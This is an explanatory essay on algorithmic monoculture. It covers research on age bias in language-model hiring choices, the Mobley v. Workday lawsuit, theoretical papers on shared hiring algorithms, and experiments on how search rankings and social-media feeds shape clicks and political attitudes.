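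In each test, a model chose which of two applicants to interview for a vacancy. The vacancies covered 76 occupations. The researchers changed only the name and graduation year on one of the profiles, to suggest a different race, gender or age. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that applicant less than half the time. About 1% of applicants would have been excluded if the models had chosen at random, and about half if they had always agreed, since one applicant in every pair has to lose.

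Most of the rise in exclusion came from growing agreement between models about candidates' qualifications. Post-training raised the average correlation between two models' decisions by 0.38 with the effects of race, gender and age averaged out, but raised the correlation between their demographic biases by only 0.09. Much of the extra exclusion could therefore reflect more accurate assessments, which an employer looking for the stronger candidate would welcome.

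The same qualifications appeared with every combination of race, gender and age, so better judgement can't explain the differences between groups. The finished models excluded 20.1% of older applicants (aged 45 to 58) and 14.5% of younger ones (22 to 35). Post-training lowered older applicants' chances of being chosen by an average of 3.6 percentage points relative to younger ones, and eight of the ten models moved in this direction. Race and gender had smaller and less consistent effects, and the models more often favoured Black and female applicants.

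The developer of one model, Olmo, has published versions from several points in its post-training. Olmo's penalty for older applicants grew from about 5 percentage points to 10 during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The influence of qualifications on its choices also grew most during this step.

The researchers in this experiment created fictional applicants from statistics about real careers and described each in only a few lines, without a full résumé. They tested only models that could run on a single graphics processor, the largest with 35 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the larger models that employers can buy.

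The percentages also depend heavily on how the researchers asked the question. When they asked for a score out of ten for one applicant, exclusion rose from less than 1% in the base models to about half in the post-trained ones. With both questions, exclusion was more common after post-training and older applicants fared worse, but 17.3% is not an estimate of how many job-seekers are shut out in practice.

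### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. In a California lawsuit, Derek Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through it since 2017 and that every employer turned him down. He argues that Workday's AI tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

A hundred rejections are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because the chance of getting that many without bias depends on how often ordinary applicants get interviews. If they had a 10% chance each time, about 1 in 38,000 would be rejected a hundred times in a row, but at 2%, about 13% would be. Mobley therefore needs evidence about how the tools treat large numbers of people.

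In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over so they could join the age claim. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Workday objected that there was no single policy to challenge because customers can "enable, disable, use, or ignore" its features. Judge Lin replied that the applicants shared one central question, whether Workday's system puts people over 40 at a disadvantage, and that the answer would not depend on how much weight each employer gave to its recommendations. At that stage, Mobley needed only plausible allegations, and the order did not decide whether they were true.

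The complaint is also connected to the pymetrics study, because it alleges that Workday's screening tools integrate pymetrics through a product called Workday Assessment Connector. Workday told the court that this product only connects employers to other companies' AI features, but offered no evidence for this at the time.

Workday has had two further defeats, according to Law360's running list of news about *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June 2026 the company failed to have claims under California law removed, and in July the judge refused to let it immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring this kind of age claim.

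The plaintiffs have since asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability. On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed this and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog report that quotes from both filings, sets out the company's arguments.

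Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says the case concerns three separate features. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Two companies built them using different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday also says that for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI scored them.

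The argument about configuration bears on claim (b) as well as on the lawsuit. If Workday's customers choose their own settings, they have much of the control over who gets an interview, but Workday has more of it if most customers keep the defaults. Workday says that over 11,500 organisations use its software. However, separate tools do not guarantee independent results. The pymetrics models were mostly separate, and each was trained on data from a different client's employees, yet they rejected the same people more often than chance would predict.

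Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. But people join such a lawsuit because employers have rejected them, so their accounts would mostly describe rejections whether or not the tools made any difference. Comparing the rejection rates of all applicants to the two sets of employers would provide strong evidence.

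The plaintiffs' evidence also has a gap. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the two sides exchanged do not include it, and declined to give an opinion on whether the tools caused the rejections. Judge Lin is due to hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027, and the court has not yet ruled on whether the tools discriminate.

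## Is one shared algorithm worse than many different ones?

Employers who share a hiring filter may reject many of the same people, as the pymetrics data suggest, but they may still have a good reason to share it if it judges applicants better than their own recruiters do. However, *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that sharing a more accurate filter does not necessarily give all of them better employees.

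In the model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rely on its own recruiter or on a ranking from the only vendor, whose algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person on its list who is still available. The theorem states that however accurate the recruiters are, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm should use whatever the other firm does, even though both firms would hire better people on average if they both used their own recruiters. It holds under two conditions that many standard models of ranking errors meet.

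To see how this can happen, suppose there are three candidates. Dana is excellent and the other two are equally mediocre, so all that matters is whether a firm hires Dana. The algorithm ranks her first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. Each recruiter ranks her first 50% of the time, second 25% and last 25%.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on the same list, so they both miss Dana when she is last, which happens 20% of the time. If both use recruiters, the first firm misses her 50% of the time. The second recruiter then chooses between Dana and one other person. This recruiter ranks Dana first 50% of the time and second 25% of the time. When she is second, there is a 50% chance that the first firm has already hired the person above her, so the second firm hires her 62.5% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25). Both firms therefore miss her 18.75% of the time (0.5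 × 0.375), compared with 20% when they share the algorithm.

The table gives one firm's chance of hiring Dana, averaged over hiring first and hiring second.

| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 40% |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it and get 40% each instead of 40.6%. Their combined result would be best if only one of them used it, because the second firm would then reassess anyone the first had missed. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee that has made one hire and needs another. It can take the next name on its list or meet again the next day and rank everyone afresh, and under the paper's conditions it should meet again.

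The loss from sharing an algorithm is usually small in their examples. In one case with three candidates, sharing lowered the total quality of the hires by about 4%, and in a case with three firms, the average quality fell from 0.552 to 0.551. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the recruiters, sharing it is better. In some models of ranking errors, independence makes no difference, and in at least one, a firm does better by copying its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

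Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when firms choose their own sources of advice, the total value of their hires is at least half of the best they could have achieved with those sources, provided each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Employers therefore have only a modest reason to worry about sharing an algorithm, but most critics of monoculture are more worried about the applicants.

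### When the same mistake happens everywhere

Suppose Ruth applies for a job, and the employer's hiring filter marks down everyone who went to her college because a few people in its training data went there and happened to be bad employees. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that if only one employer uses this filter, that employer does not wrong Ruth by rejecting her. The rejection is arbitrary in their sense, meaning that it does not serve the employer's own aims, but employers do not owe it to applicants to pursue those aims efficiently. Ruth would have a complaint if the employer had rejected her for her race, or perhaps if it had broken a promise about its criteria.

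If every employer uses the filter, Ruth is shut out of work altogether. Creel and Hellman hold that a harm this large needs a justification, and that an arbitrary filter has none. The only justification for an accurate filter is that it helps the companies that use it, which may not be enough. On their view, the wrong lies in the repeated rejection, and it is worse when more employers use the filter or when what people are denied is more important. Having several vendors may not prevent this if they all train on the same data.

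*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar et al., 2023), which Creel also co-wrote, reaches a similar conclusion from Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks. A bottleneck is a narrow place through which people must pass to reach other opportunities. Its severity depends on how many people and opportunities it affects, and on whether it is an absolute bar or only a preference. Its legitimacy depends on how well its users can justify it.

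Fishkin borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a society gives all its wealth and esteem to warriors, chosen by a contest at age sixteen. Children of warriors win more often because they are better fed and trained. But even if every child had the same upbringing and the contest picked the best fighters, a gifted musician would have no route to a good life. Jain and colleagues conclude that a severe bottleneck can call for intervention even if it is legitimate. A fair and accurate résumé filter could therefore be objectionable if every employer rejected everyone with a low score.

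### The same number of jobs

These arguments count against a shared algorithm only if using different algorithms would shut fewer people out, or shut them out less completely. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that in hiring it would do neither. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without one however the firms rank them, so a shared algorithm changes who those ten are but not how many there are. Nor does a shared ranking mean that a person rejected by one firm is rejected by all, because once the first firm has hired its top candidate, the next firm hires the runner-up.

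Using 90 different algorithms instead of one makes it much less likely that the same person will be in the bottom ten of every list, but Hedden and Raghavan point out that someone can miss out without being near the bottom of any list. If every algorithm ranks her second and each ranks a different person first, every firm can hire its top-ranked candidate and leave her without a job.

Their smallest case has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that each hire one person. Firm 1 chooses first, and every ranking is equally likely. If the firms share a ranking, there are six possibilities, and C comes last in two of them. If they rank separately, there are 36 pairs of rankings, and C goes without a job in two situations:

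- Firm 1 ranks A first (two of its six rankings) and Firm 2 ranks B above C (three of its six), which accounts for 2 × 3 = 6 pairs.
- Firm 1 ranks B first and Firm 2 ranks A above C, which accounts for another 6.

That makes 12 pairs out of 36, so C's chance of missing out is one third either way.

The answer had to be one third, because one of the three people must miss out and random rankings give each the same chance. The example corrects a mistake in reasoning, but it is not evidence of how real filters rank people.

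It also assumes that the firms fill every job. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) models firms that all decide at the same time whom to interview. If two firms share a ranking and each interviews only the top candidate, they interview the same person and one job stays empty. Hedden and Raghavan accept that this congestion is possible but see no evidence that it would raise unemployment much.

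A critic could also object that a shared algorithm might leave the same people jobless year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent work, and that using different algorithms does not guarantee that different people miss out each year. Suppose Firm 1 ranks three candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A. Firm 1 hires A and Firm 2 hires C. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, Firm 1 hires C and Firm 2 hires A, so B is left without a job both times.

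This answer is less convincing if every employer's filter marks applicants down for employment gaps. Such a filter responds to new information, but in a way that keeps the same people out.

### Who gains and who loses

Hedden and Raghavan take the point about fixed numbers from *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023), which models a market with many firms and applicants. Each applicant has a true value, which firms estimate with some random error. Under monoculture all firms make the same error, while under polyculture, where firms use different algorithms, each makes its own. Firms make offers to applicants whose estimated value is above a common cutoff, which settles at the level that fills every job. Applicants then take the offer they like best.

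In one of their simulated markets, 1,000 applicants compete for 500 jobs at 25 firms. Their assumptions imply roughly these chances for a strong applicant, who is better than 75% of the others, and a weak one, who is better than 25%:

| | Shared algorithm | 25 independent algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Strong applicant gets a job | 75% | Over 99% |
| Strong applicant gets her first choice | 75% | 29% |
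| Weak applicant gets a job | 25% | 0% |

With 25 independent scores, almost every applicant gets at least one that is too high, so the cutoff rises until only strong applicants can reach it. The firms therefore hire the best people without exchanging any information. With a shared algorithm, one error can keep a strong applicant out everywhere or let a weak one in. But anyone who receives one offer receives them all and can take her favourite job.

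Firms gain when they use different algorithms (polyculture), while the applicants who find work tend to get jobs they like better when firms share one (monoculture). A strong applicant who badly needs a job should prefer polyculture, though one who cares mostly about a particular employer might prefer monoculture.

Polyculture also favors people who can apply more widely, because each application gives them another independent score. Peng and Garg worry about this in college admissions. In 2021–22, American students who submitted at least 15 applications through a shared admissions service were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. In the model, extra applications do not improve anyone's chance of a place under monoculture.

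These results depend on the type of error. Hedden and Raghavan note that later work by Peng and Garg reversed the main finding when very large errors are fairly common. With enough firms, hiring under polyculture then becomes no better than choosing at random, because some applicants will get extremely high scores by error and be hired over more able ones.

### What many algorithms can learn

Hedden and Raghavan concede that, when a shared algorithm is only about as good as each separate one, using a variety of algorithms pools more information, as in Peng and Garg's model, and explores more.

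Exploration means trying options that look worse now but might turn out to be better. Suppose people who retrained late in life make excellent accountants, but there is a 20% chance that the first few hired will do badly. A shared algorithm that learns from those few may stop recommending such people, and then it will never get the data that would correct its mistake. If five algorithms each learned from separate hires, the chance that all five would stop recommending them is about 0.03% (0.2^5).

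Hedden and Raghavan prove a version of this for agents who repeatedly choose between two options and always pick the one with the better record so far. Over a long enough period, agents who share one record are more likely to misjudge which option is better than agents split into groups with separate records. In hiring, firms have to try some other candidates because they cannot all employ the same favourite. Even so, polyculture did better in Hedden and Raghavan's simulations of 100 candidates over 200 rounds of hiring.

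They then argue that monoculture can recover these advantages by using an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines the judgements of many. In simulated markets with 1,000 candidates, a shared ranking based on the average of all the firms' estimates led to the best hires. Polyculture came a close second, and an ordinary shared algorithm was further behind. In the 200-round simulations, the ensemble also led to better hires overall than polyculture.

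But somebody would have to build the combined algorithm. One firm may use a personality test while another reads applicants' social media, and combining the two might not be worthwhile. Hedden and Raghavan admit that asking every hiring manager for an opinion might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. On the other hand, real polyculture is less useful than it is in the models, because recruiters and algorithms tend to share some of their errors.

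### Where places are not fixed

Hedden and Raghavan accept that more people would get jobs under polyculture if every firm hired everyone above a fixed score, but they reply that this amounts to assuming that polyculture creates jobs. That is a good reply for hiring, but a fixed threshold is closer to what happens in several of the other systems that Ruth met.

**Credit.** If lenders can fund everyone who passes, sharing a score leaves more people without a lender, as in the earlier calculation with ten employers. Hedden and Raghavan treat total lending as roughly fixed because creditors have a limited amount to lend. That may be true of a small lender this month, but a bank that expects to profit from more loans can often raise more money. The truth is probably in between, so a shared score could leave more people without credit. Some of the extra loans under polyculture would be mistakes,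 since an applicant needs to fool only one lender.

An insurer can usually accept anyone whose premium covers their expected claims, so refusing one driver does not free up a place for another. When all insurers use the same score, its errors can therefore leave more people uninsured.

**Benefits.** A claimant cannot take a housing claim to a rival agency, so a shared algorithm matters when agencies that handle different benefits rely on the same score. One false suspicion of fraud could then stop several payments at once. Other claimants would not necessarily gain from this, because everyone who meets the conditions for a benefit is normally entitled to it.

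**Visibility.** The first page of search results has a fixed number of places, but the same website can appear on every search engine's first page. If three engines each show ten results, a shared ranking puts ten websites on a first page, while different rankings could put up to thirty there. Hedden and Raghavan concede the same about film awards, since every jury can choose the same actor. They add that juries would have a reason to differ, because nobody would watch a second ceremony that repeated the first. Search engines have less reason to differ if most people use only one.

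So the reply works best where places are limited and nobody can take more than one. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

### When every system ranks the same group low

Even if the number of jobs is fixed, it matters who goes without. Suppose ten of the 100 candidates for 90 jobs are over 60. If all the firms share one algorithm and it ranks those ten last, none of them gets a job. If each firm has its own algorithm and only some are biased against older people, a few of the ten will probably find work. But if every firm's algorithm ranks them last, all ten miss out even though the algorithms differ.

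Whether monoculture or polyculture is worse therefore depends on how similar the algorithms' biases are. Hedden and Raghavan show that either can be worse. If every available algorithm ranks some group last, but not always the same group, monoculture is certain to exclude one group completely, while polyculture might not. If no algorithm is that biased, monoculture cannot exclude a whole group, but polyculture still could by chance.

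Bone and colleagues tested ten language models and found that post-training made eight of them less favourable to older applicants. This is closer to the case of a shared bias, so employers would have done little for these applicants by switching between the models. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that a single biased algorithm might even be easier to correct, because an investigator can trace the outcome to one ranking. That helps only if the investigator can get access to the algorithm and somebody can make the vendor change it.

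Kleinberg and colleagues proved a limit on losses, but it offers these applicants little protection. It weakens as the sources of advice become more biased, and disappears if there is no limit on the bias. It also compares firms' hires with the best hires the available sources could produce. If all the sources undervalue older people, even those hires may leave older people out. Peng and Garg say that their results do not address racial or socioeconomic bias.

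### Who sets the ranking?

So far, the dispute has been about claim (a), access to jobs and other goods, and has mostly left out claim (b), that power moves to particular actors. Even if ten out of 100 people always go without a job, it matters whether somebody can choose which ten.

Any employer can guarantee a person a job by hiring her, but keeping her out of every job requires control of a shared ranking. In the three-candidate case, whoever sets a shared ranking can guarantee that C gets no job by putting C last. Someone who sets only Firm 1's ranking can raise C's chance of missing out from one third to one half, and someone who sets only Firm 2's can raise it to two thirds. With 100 candidates and 90 firms, if the other firms rank at random, controlling one firm's ranking would raise a given person's chance of missing out from 10% to 11% at most.

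Competition would limit this influence. Hedden and Raghavan argue that if a shared algorithm overlooks good candidates, a rival firm can profit by hiring them. But competition gives a vendor no reason to choose fairly between equally good candidates. Creel and Hellman describe a pool of 1,000 applicants, ten of them well qualified, in which one model misses only Alice and another misses only Juan. The models are equally accurate, so a vendor could choose either without losing customers. An ensemble would not remove this influence, because somebody has to decide how much weight each model gets.

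None of these papers is mainly about that influence. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume a single vendor whose ranking differs from the true one only by random error, so the vendor has nothing to decide. Hedden and Raghavan remark that no social planner can simply choose the right algorithm, but they don't ask what a vendor could do with that choice. Creel and Hellman come closer, warning of a "monopoly of opportunity" and proposing to make it illegal for one company's algorithms to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending, but their main objection is that people are shut out.

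Jain and colleagues address the question most directly, and conclude that the number of decision-makers does not matter in itself. Fishkin calls for "a plurality of sources of authority" as one of his principles, but Jain and colleagues value this only if it gives more people access to opportunities. They imagine a rich society in which one decision-maker uses one algorithm to give 99% of people a good life, and excludes a different 1% each year. They count this as the kind of pluralism that matters. In Lazar's terms, however, that decision-maker has power over everyone, and could choose to exclude the same 1% again next year.

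## How much do ranking systems decide who is seen and believed?

Whoever sets a hiring filter that all employers share can choose which applicants go without a job. A company that runs a search engine or a social media feed can make a similar choice about which websites people visit and whose posts they read. Ruth's bookkeeping website appears on the second page of search results, and she probably loses clients to the firms on the first. That supports claim (a), since the ranking affects her visibility. Claim (b), that power moves to particular actors, depends on how many clients the search company could give her or take away by changing its algorithm.

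### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a way to measure this kind of influence. A firm's performative power is the largest average change in people's behaviour that the firm could cause by changing its algorithm. In symbols:

P = sup_{f ∈ F} (1/|U|) Σ_{u ∈ U} E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

U is the set of people who use the service, |U| is the number of them, and F is the set of changes the firm could make. For each person u, z(u) describes what they do now, and z_f(u) describes what they would do if the firm made change f. The function "dist" measures how far apart these are, and E takes the expected value, because nobody's behaviour is perfectly predictable. Adding up the results for everyone and dividing by |U| gives the average effect of one change, and "sup" (supremum) gives the largest average effect across all the changes in F.

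Suppose a video platform could make one of two changes. The first would make every user watch five more minutes of political videos a day. The second would make half its users watch ten more minutes and the other half ten fewer, leaving the total unchanged. Counting increases and decreases alike, viewing would change by an average of five minutes per user in the first case and ten in the second. The platform's performative power is the larger figure, ten minutes.

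Performative power is close to what Lazar calls the degree of power, averaged over a population. The measure doesn't account for the size of that population, so a blog with a hundred readers could score as high as a search engine with a billion users. It also doesn't show who benefits. Hardt and colleagues treat power and harm as separate concepts, and see a high score as a reason to investigate a firm.

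An investigator can estimate a firm's performative power without deciding which companies are its competitors or working out its goals. But competition still affects that power. Hardt and colleagues proved, in a simple economic model, that two competing firms have no performative power if their services are perfect substitutes. They also proved in that model that a firm has more performative power if it can treat each user differently.

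Real search engines face less competition than that. In *Market or Markets?*, Hu, Gleason and colleagues (2024) recorded the browsing of 926 Americans in late 2020 and found that Google received 71.8% of their searches on general search engines. The paper also cites earlier research in which people switched between these engines in only 4% of search sessions.

### What is a higher place worth?

Outsiders cannot try every change a firm could make, but the effect of any one change gives a minimum for P. Hardt and colleagues took an example from a 2015 study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam. An advert in the second slot got an average of 233 clicks for every 10,000 times it appeared. Moving it to the first slot added 48 clicks, an increase of 21%.

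The advertiser in the first slot gains from this, and so does the search company that sells the slots. If every advertiser can bid for that slot on the same terms, the effect does not favour any particular one.

Position seems to matter more in the ordinary, unpaid results. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) recruited 85 volunteers to install a browser extension that rearranged their search results at random. The extension hid each page for about 40 milliseconds while it did this, too briefly for people to notice. Over five months, the researchers collected about 45,600 usable clicks, nearly all on Google.

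People clicked on Google's top result 43% of the time. When a browser extension swapped it with the second result, they clicked on it 24% of the time, and when it was swapped with the third, about 16%. Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average. But Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when moved there, so people did not choose by position alone.

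Random swaps like these favour no one in particular. To help or harm a particular business, a search company would have to keep moving it in the same direction. In 2017, the European Commission concluded that Google had done this to rival comparison-shopping websites, demoting them while showing its own service in prominent boxes. It fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

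Mendler-Dünner and colleagues estimated the combined effect of listing the top result one place lower and showing a shopping box and top adverts. In searches where Google normally shows a shopping box, the demoted result got 66% fewer clicks than when it was listed first on a page without the box or top adverts. These searches made up only 3.2% of the data, so this figure is less certain than the others.

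The damage to a website also depends on how else people reach it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a hypothetical shopping website that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, 70% of whom find it in one of the top two places. Suppose demotion would lose it 53% of the visitors who find it there, a little below 66% because a website in second place has fewer visitors to lose. Google could then redirect about 30% of the website's traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53). If only 10% of its visitors came from Google, the same demotion would reduce its traffic by less than 4%.

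The researchers had contacted the 85 volunteers personally, so other people may behave differently. However, the European Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain when a result dropped two places. The extension moved only the top three results, so the experiment cannot show what Ruth would gain by moving from the second page to the first.

### Search rankings and votes

Changes in political opinion are harder to measure than clicks. The best-known early attempt to measure them was a 2015 paper by the psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, which reported five experiments with 4,556 participants in the United States and India. Epstein, Newland and colleagues (2025), in *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, summarise its finding as a shift in the voting preferences of 20% to 80% of undecided voters.

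The 2025 experiment used a similar method but combined three systems, so it bears more directly on cumulative effects. Its 536 American participants knew almost nothing about Australian politics. They read short descriptions of the two main candidates for prime minister in Australia's 2019 election and said whom they would vote for. They then used imitations of Google, X (formerly Twitter) and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, in random order. For 365 participants, all three imitations favoured the same candidate.

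The imitation search engine ranked real web pages so that those favourable to one candidate were at the top. The imitation of X showed an alert, apparently from the company, saying that the other candidate had been caught spending taxpayers' money on a holiday. The imitation voice assistant slanted its answer to one question about the candidates' policies towards the favoured candidate.

After the first system, 42.4% more people supported the favoured candidate than at the start. This rose to 56.5% after the second and 66.7% after the third. If 50 out of 100 people had supported the candidate at the start, about 71 would have done so after the first system, 78 after the second and 83 after the third. The three systems, which worked in different ways, had a larger effect together than the first had alone, although each added less than the one before.

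These numbers would probably be much smaller in a real election. The participants had never heard of the candidates, had nothing at stake, and answered the questions within minutes of seeing the biased material. Real voters also hear from friends, campaigns and journalists. Even in the laboratory, the results vary with the design of the experiment. In *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, another 2025 paper from Epstein's group, three rounds of biased search results raised support for a candidate by only 22.6%.

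The experimenters also made all three systems favour the same candidate. If one platform had favoured the other candidate, some of the effects might have cancelled out, but Epstein and colleagues did not test this. They speculate that large technology companies share political values and might therefore push voters in the same direction. The experiment shows that somebody who controlled several rankings could influence people who have few other sources of information. It does not show that any company has done this, or that the biases of real platforms align.

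### What happens when people change their feeds?

Field experiments avoid some of these problems because they study real users on real platforms. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), researchers worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 American election. They replaced some users' normal feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first.

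Guess and colleagues found that people with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms than people with algorithmic feeds. They also saw more political content, more content from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. Yet the researchers detected no effect on political attitudes or polarisation. The algorithm therefore benefited the platforms by holding people's attention for longer, but there was no sign that it won support for either political side.

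An experiment on X had a different result. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied 4,965 American users in the summer of 2023, without the company's help. About three quarters normally used X's default algorithmic feed, and the others had chosen a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, so some people switched in each direction.

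The table shows results for the roughly 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed.

| | Stayed on the chronological feed | Switched to the algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

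People who switched to the algorithmic feed also gave higher priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. The change in opinions seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Switching did not measurably increase people's attachment to a party or their hostility to the other side. Turning the algorithm off had no such effects. Among people who started with the algorithmic feed, those who left it and those who kept it differed by at most about one percentage point on each row of the table.

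The researchers also compared what the two feeds showed the same people, and found that the algorithmic feed favoured some speakers over others. Posts with a conservative slant were about 20% more likely to appear in it, and liberal ones about 3% more likely. Posts from political activists were 27% more likely to appear, and posts from entertainment accounts were also more likely to, while posts from news organisations were 58% less likely.

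It is less clear whether anybody at X intended this. The posts in the algorithmic feed had also received almost five times as many likes, so the pattern could come from an algorithm that picks popular posts. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm prioritized right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. But a platform's owner can change its algorithm, and so has power over these speakers whether or not the owner planned the current pattern.

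In a third experiment, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to move posts up or down in people's X feeds if the posts expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, 1,256 American users took part during the 2024 election campaign. Moving such posts down made people feel less negative about the other party, and moving them up made people feel more negative.

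This is evidence that a ranking can affect hostility between parties when it moves the posts that express it, so X could change how its users feel about their political opponents. The researchers chose which posts to move, so the result does not show whom X's own algorithm favours.

### Why both kinds of result can be right

The results might differ because Guess and colleagues studied Facebook and Instagram in 2020, while Gauthier and colleagues studied X in 2023. But they might differ even if the algorithms had been identical, because Guess and colleagues only tested turning the algorithm off. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect when they turned it off on X.

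One explanation is that an algorithm's effects can persist after people stop using it. X's algorithm introduced some people to conservative activists, whom they then followed. These activists would still appear in a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows. To check this, Gauthier and colleagues compared people's chronological feeds at the end of the experiment. The feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had never switched.

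The people who had chosen a chronological feed may also be easier to influence for some other reason. Differences in age, education and similar characteristics did not explain the results, but the researchers could not rule out differences in personality. So it is uncertain how the algorithm first affected most users, who were already using it when the experiment began.

Another explanation is that all these experiments compare people who live in the same society. Suppose a feed algorithm rewards angry posts, so politicians write angrier ones and newspapers report them. Suppose this makes everyone 5 points more hostile on a 100-point scale, whichever feed they use, and using the algorithmic feed adds another 0.2 points. The algorithm's total effect on users of that feed would be 5.2 points, but an experiment that moved people between feeds would measure only the 0.2, and would probably be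 too small to detect even that.

The comparison misses the 5 points because they affect both groups equally. A longer experiment would not help if it still compared people in the same society. Researchers could learn more by varying the algorithm between whole communities.

Small experiments can also make an effect look too large. A browser extension can show 85 people a different website at the top of their search results without the website's competitors noticing. If Google made the change for everyone, the competitors might redesign their pages or buy adverts, and win back some of their visitors. Hardt and colleagues also had to assume that one person's results do not affect another person's clicks. That assumption is reasonable for searches over a short period, but less so for political opinions, which people discuss.

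A study that finds no effect of an algorithm on individuals does not rule out other political effects. But anyone who claims such an effect needs separate evidence, such as a change in what politicians post after a platform changes its algorithm.

### Answers written by AI

A website that drops from first to second place in search results still gets some visitors, but it may get none if the search engine answers the question itself. *A Research Vision for Web Search on Emerging Topics* (2025) notes that most search engines now add features such as AI-written summaries to some results. Being used as a source, being named and being visited used to go together, but a summary can use a website without naming it, or name it without bringing it visitors. A tax adviser might write a page about filing deadlines that a summary relies on and cites, but get no clients from it because readers already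 have their answer.

Before AI summaries became common, search companies had already added other features above or beside the ordinary results, and these took visitors from other websites. Where Google's shopping boxes appeared in the experiment by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, they received 22.4% of the clicks, most of which would otherwise have gone to ordinary results. In a study by Benjamin Edelman and Zhenyu Lai, cited by Hu and colleagues, Google's flight-search box reduced unpaid clicks to travel agencies by 55% and increased clicks on their adverts by 65%. The agencies therefore had to pay Google for more of their visitors.

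Simple answer boxes seem to have a similar effect. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, a 2022 paper from Epstein's group, found in laboratory experiments that people clicked on fewer search results when an answer appeared above them. AI-written summaries can answer more kinds of question than these boxes, so they may well reduce visits further. But none of these studies measured AI summaries, so the studies do not show how many readers publishers are losing to the summaries.

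They also don't show whether AI answers draw attention to fewer websites. Suppose an ordinary results page lists ten websites and a summary cites three. Over 1,000 searches, the summaries could cite the same three websites every time or 3,000 different ones. A researcher could test for concentration by comparing the share of citations that goes to the ten most-cited websites with the share of ordinary links that goes to the ten most-listed ones. Both shares would have to come from the same searches, because summaries may appear mainly for certain kinds of question.

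If a few websites received most of the citations in AI answers, they would be more visible than others but would not necessarily gain power. The company that runs the answering system would control which sources are cited, and could at any time replace even an encyclopedia that appears in half of all answers.

### Being seen and being believed

A ranking can make a speaker more visible without making that speaker more credible. The search experiments do not clearly separate these two effects. Participants in the 2025 experiment clicked more often on the highest-ranked pages and spent longer reading them. Those whose top results favoured one candidate may have changed their minds simply because they read more material favouring that candidate, even if they gave no thought to the ranking.

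A cleaner test would be to have everyone read the same page, but tell half of them it was the first result and the other half it was the thirtieth. If the first group believed the page more, the ranking itself would have added credibility.

Epstein and colleagues think rankings do add credibility, because of habit. Most searches are for simple facts, and the top result usually has the right answer, so people learn to trust high-ranked results. They may keep doing so when they search for something with no single right answer, such as which candidate is better. This explanation is plausible. Such a habit would favour whoever ranks highest, and would give the search company influence over what people believe as well as what they read.

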